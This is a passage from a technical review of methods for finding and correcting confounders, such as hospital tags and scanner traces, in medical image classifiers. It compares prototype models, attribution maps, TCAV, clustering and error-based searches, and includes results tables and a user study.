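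Finally, the confounder may never have had a prototype of its own. Bontempelli and colleagues argue that a confounder can influence a ProtoPNet's output only if the prototypes recognise it. Its influence does have to pass through some prototype's score, but that prototype need not look like the confounder. A difference in brightness between scanners, for example, could slightly raise the scores of many lung prototypes. The person then finds nothing to mark, and the repair leaves the effect unchanged. The assessor can discover this before any repair by adding the confounder and finding that the score changes although no listed prototype shows it.

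If the tag shares a prototype with a core feature, the developer can try to split the prototype first. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel et al., 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method for PIP-Net that copies the mixed prototype together with its last-layer weights. A person or an algorithm sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups, and fine-tuning trains each copy on one group while the rest of the network stays fixed. Michalski and colleagues designed the method to make prototypes easier to understand, but after the split a developer could remove the copy that responds to the tag. Splitting would not help with a brightness shift that affects every patch, so the developer would have to change the training data instead.

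## Judging the finished classifier, including confounders nobody has listed

By the end of training and repair, an assessor has measured how much each planted confounder changes the predictions and whether the explanation marks it. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the final assessment has to report them separately. It also has to cover confounders that nobody thought of.

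### A joint verdict for known confounders

Suppose an assessor has tested four chest X-ray classifiers with a hospital tag. The accuracy gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set. Disclosure is measured by confounder sensitivity, which would be 0.10 by chance. Suppose also that controls trained with uninformative tags scored close to chance for models 1 to 3.

| Model | Accuracy gap | Flips | Explanation | Robust? | Discloses? | Fit for |
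|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 1% | 0.75 in its deliberately confounded copy | yes | yes, judging by the copy | use in hospitals with other tagging habits |
| 2 | 25 points | 30% | 0.80 | no | yes | finding and repairing the fault |
| 3 | 25 points | 30% | 0.10 | no | no | nothing |
| 4 | 2 points | 1% | marks the tag on 60% of images where it has no effect | yes | not usefully | predictions without the map |

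A doctor supervising Model 2 could not catch all of its errors by discarding every diagnosis whose map marks the tag. Some errors occur because a tag is missing, and the map has nothing to mark in those images. Model 3's predictions are equally poor, but it is more dangerous because its maps don't show that it relies on the tag.

Model 4's map gives too many false alarms to be useful as a warning. Suppose the tag matters in only 10 of 1,000 tagged images, and the map marks it in all 10. The map also marks the tag in 594 of the other 990, so only 1.7% of its warnings are correct.

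Averaging the measures into one score would hide these differences. If the score is the mean of disclosure and the share of predictions that do not flip, model 1 gets 0.87, model 2 0.75 and model 3 0.40. A model with 1% flips and a disclosure of 0.51 would tie with model 2, although the tag changes far fewer of its diagnoses. If model 4's confounded copy had a disclosure of 0.95, because its maps mark nearly every tag, model 4 would come first with 0.97. It is safer to set separate limits for the accuracy gap, flips, disclosure and false alarms, and to report each result.

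### Post hoc explanations and an unknown signal

These verdicts apply only to the tag. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the user of an explanation does not know which signal to look for. They planted their tag, stripes or background blur in one class of hand radiographs, knee radiographs or dog photographs, and compared the explanations of reliant and normal models in three ways:

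- Detection compares the reliant model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag.
- False alarm compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the same ideal map, or with the reliant model's map.
- Cause for concern compares the two models' maps of an image without the tag. If these maps look alike, a developer who has only untagged images gets no warning.

For attribution maps, they measured structural similarity and read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on knee radiographs:

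| Method | Detection | False alarm, against ideal map | False alarm, against reliant model | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Guided Backpropagation had the highest detection value in all three tasks but also the highest false-alarm value against the ideal map, so its rank depends on which measure is used. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, barely distinguished the two models on the knee radiographs. All the methods were poor at showing reliance on the blur.

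The low cause-for-concern values mean that the two models' maps of untagged images differed, except with Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps do not indicate an unknown tag or stripe. A developer usually has no second model for comparison, and two normal models trained separately might differ just as much.

The second kind of explanation they tested was a concept activation method, TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "hospital tag". When the tag or stripe was among the concepts, a statistical test separated the concept scores of models that relied on it from those of normal models, but the test failed for the blur. With only the other concepts, it found no difference for any signal. The scores may still have differed, but the result would have given a developer nothing to act on. TCAV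 was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps.

The third kind ranks training images by their estimated influence on the model's loss for a test image. For models that relied on the signal, more of the top-ranked images contained it, even when the signal was the blur. A developer who doesn't know the signal might check whether the top-ranked images belong to the right class. But since only one class has the tag, the top-ranked images for a tagged test image of that class can be from the right class and also have the tag. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this check can create false confidence.

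### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
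|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant model. Uninformed participants gave it a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations, compared with 4 without one. SmoothGrad and TCAV made some difference, because uninformed participants who saw them rated the normal model a point higher than the reliant one. But a median of 3 means participants were undecided, and an undecided developer may still release the model.

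These methods are better suited to confirming a suspected confounder. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and computing the explanation for the class it accompanies.

### What the study leaves open about inherently interpretable models

All three kinds of explanation were post hoc. An inherently interpretable model with a global explanation could avoid one of the obstacles, because the developer wouldn't need to pick an image that contains the tag. A prototype model can list the tag among its prototypes for "ill", and Attri-Net can show it on the class centre. Someone who isn't expecting a tag might still not notice it or understand what it means.

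The user study by Enouen and Galhotra doesn't settle this. They explained shortcut learning to participants with the example of wolves and snow, and asked them to mark concepts that did not focus on the correct object. For Post-hoc CBM, they also added some possibly spurious concepts to the list. Their participants were therefore like the informed group in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. A direct test would show uninformed people explanations from a prototype model that relies on a tag and from a control trained with uninformative tags, and ask whether they would deploy each model.

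### Grouping explanations and concepts

A developer who does not suspect a particular confounder can look for groups of images that the model treats unusually. SpRAy does this by clustering attribution maps, but its clusters depend on where features appear in the image. If the same tag appears in opposite corners of two images, the maps highlight areas that do not overlap, so they look unrelated. Pahde and colleagues also clustered the relevance of features inside the network, taking each feature's highest relevance anywhere in the image, so that a tag can produce a similar pattern wherever it appears.

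They tested both versions on a ResNet-50 that recognises melanoma. Clustering the maps grouped together images with a black circle around the lesion, like the edge of a microscope's view, but left images with rulers scattered among the others. Clustering the internal relevance revealed both groups. They also grouped the internal features by how similarly the model used them across images, and found groups that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint.

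The right method depended on the confounder. A planted increase in the brightness of chest X-rays was hard to see among the grouped features but easy to find by clustering explanations. A timestamp planted on images of the digestive tract was so dominant that it did not clearly stand out as an outlier. Pahde and colleagues suggest summarising the model's typical strategies in such cases, instead of looking only for outliers. They found every confounder they considered with at least one method, but they knew what to look for.

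Grouping requires no confounder labels, but an expert has to judge the groups, because an unusual one may reflect a rare and valid sign of disease. Once the expert has confirmed a few images, a linear classifier trained on the internal features can rank the rest. The expert corrects the highest-ranked images, and the developer refits the linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues used such rankings to find rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

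Other searches describe images in words. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models. One model captions every image, another extracts the objects and attributes mentioned, and the method identifies which of these are spuriously correlated with the tested model's answers. It needs no human labels, but it will miss anything the captions leave out. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It generates images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class and has a vision-language model describe them. Retraining with groups based on these descriptions gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. The descriptions evidently captured the known confounders in these two datasets, but this is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown ones.

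### Searching through the model's errors

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a model's errors to find confounders. If a model relies partly on water to recognise waterbirds, it will tend to miss waterbirds without water and to find waterbirds where there is only water. Their method first cuts the images that the model assigns to a class into patches, and breaks down the network's internal activations for these patches into about ten concepts. For each misclassified image, it then changes the activations a in the direction that reduces the loss L:

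a′ = a − d × ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and d is the step size. The network's weights stay the same. The method records which concepts this correction switches on or off, and gives each concept the score

S = ½ × (net share of missed images where it switches on + net share of false detections where it switches off)

Suppose the correction switches "water" on in 30 of 40 missed waterbirds and off in 2, a net share of 0.70. If it switches "water" off in 12 of 20 false detections and never on, the net share is 0.60 and S is 0.65. On Waterbirds, concepts with a score above 0.55 mostly showed background, so Vitry and colleagues used 0.55 as the threshold.

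They then removed the concepts above the threshold from the activations at prediction time, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA's blond-hair task, where gender is the confounder, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4% there, with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the comparison is much less clear. The concepts found on CelebA correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to capture hair shape and length. Vitry and colleagues suggest that patches can't capture gender as a single concept because its cues are spread over the image.

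The method requires class labels for a separate set of images, but no confounder labels. The model must also make enough errors on that set. If every ill patient in the set has a tag and no healthy patient does, the tag may cause no errors there, in which case the search cannot detect it. A core feature could also score highly if the model often misses faint examples of it, so someone still has to look at each concept's patches before removing the concept.

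### Mapping several shortcut groups

A confounder can act in different places in different images, and an average over the whole dataset can hide this. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, extend OSCAR's comparison of attribution rankings to individual images. They take the rankings of the tested model and the attribute model, remove the part of each that can be predicted from the ranking of a reference model trained on balanced data, and correlate what remains. They then group images by which grid cells contribute to this correlation and to a similar one for the task itself.

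The groups helped locate errors. On CelebA, a vision transformer misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one group. Of the ten people shown, nine were men and eight were blond, a combination rare in the training data. On all five datasets, the 20% of unseen images with the highest predicted risk contained substantially more than 20% of the errors.

Achara and colleagues also weakened internal features in the shortcut regions and strengthened those in the task regions. For a vision transformer that detects pleural effusion on chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 12.8 points, from 36.9 to 24.1. For a ResNet-50 on the same task, the gap shrank by only 0.1 points. A cell marked on the maps is not necessarily one that the model uses, because a cell can count towards a shortcut when the tested model and the attribute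 model both give it less importance than expected.

This method cannot find an attribute that nobody has listed, because it requires labels for the attribute. It also requires a roughly balanced training set for the reference model and class labels for estimating error rates. Achara and colleagues propose using other methods to find groups with many errors and then testing candidate attributes one at a time. Weakening the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help when the attribute was the medical centre or the source of the images. They suggest that differences in staining, scanners and colour calibration are spread over the image and hard to isolate by region.

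### Traces of cameras and scanners

An attribution map divides a score among regions of the image, so it cannot isolate a cause that affects the whole image. Suppose a patch model averages 64 patch values, and one scanner's processing raises each value by 0.5. The average rises by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of disease by 1.65, but no patch stands out on the map. In a network that combines information across the image, the processing might instead increase the weight given to evidence from the heart. The map would then highlight the heart more strongly, making the prediction look better supported than it is.

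In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied such traces in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. The traces came from processing, such as JPEG compression and resizing, and from camera properties, such as model and aperture. These properties correlate with image content in ordinary training data. For example, in a large collection of web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

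To test whether models learn to rely on such correlations, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They varied the share of training images that had their class's setting and gave the rest random settings. As the correlation grew stronger, a ResNet-50's features revealed more about the JPEG setting, and also about resizing, camera make and aperture. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same pairing of class and setting. A validation set split from the training data would have that pairing too, so the shortcut would look like an improvement.

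They measured the effect on predictions by classifying each test image according to its most similar reference images. In one condition, the reference images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting, and those of other classes had a different one. The other condition reversed this. The image content was the same in both, so any difference in accuracy came from the processing. This difference also grew with the correlation in the training data.

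An assessor can use similar evidence in place of a map. For compression or sharpening, the assessor can process every test image in two ways and measure how scores change and whether predictions flip, as with a planted tag. Scanners are harder to test because doctors can't X-ray patients twice just to test a classifier. The assessor can instead compare accuracy across combinations of class and scanner, though patients may also differ between scanners. A simple classifier trained to predict the scanner from the network's features can show whether those features contain the scanner's trace, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it. The clustering by Pahde and colleagues can also help, because a brightness shift that no single map can locate may still separate the explanations of many images into groups.

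Changing the training images can reduce this reliance. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, it became much less sensitive to processing and camera traces, and its accuracy on ImageNet sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. But in medicine, the same changes could erase a core feature, such as the colour of a skin lesion. The researchers also trained a linear layer to remove JPEG information from the features of finished encoders. This reduced sensitivity to other traces too, so these confounders did not simply replace one another. However, it sometimes lowered accuracy on unusual images for encoders that were already less sensitive, such as DINOv2.

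If a scanner trace still causes errors, the designer must disclose it with something other than a map, such as a separate item beside each prediction showing the scanner's measured effect on the score. For the patch model, a doctor would see that this scanner raises the log odds of disease by 0.5 and could take that into account in a borderline case.
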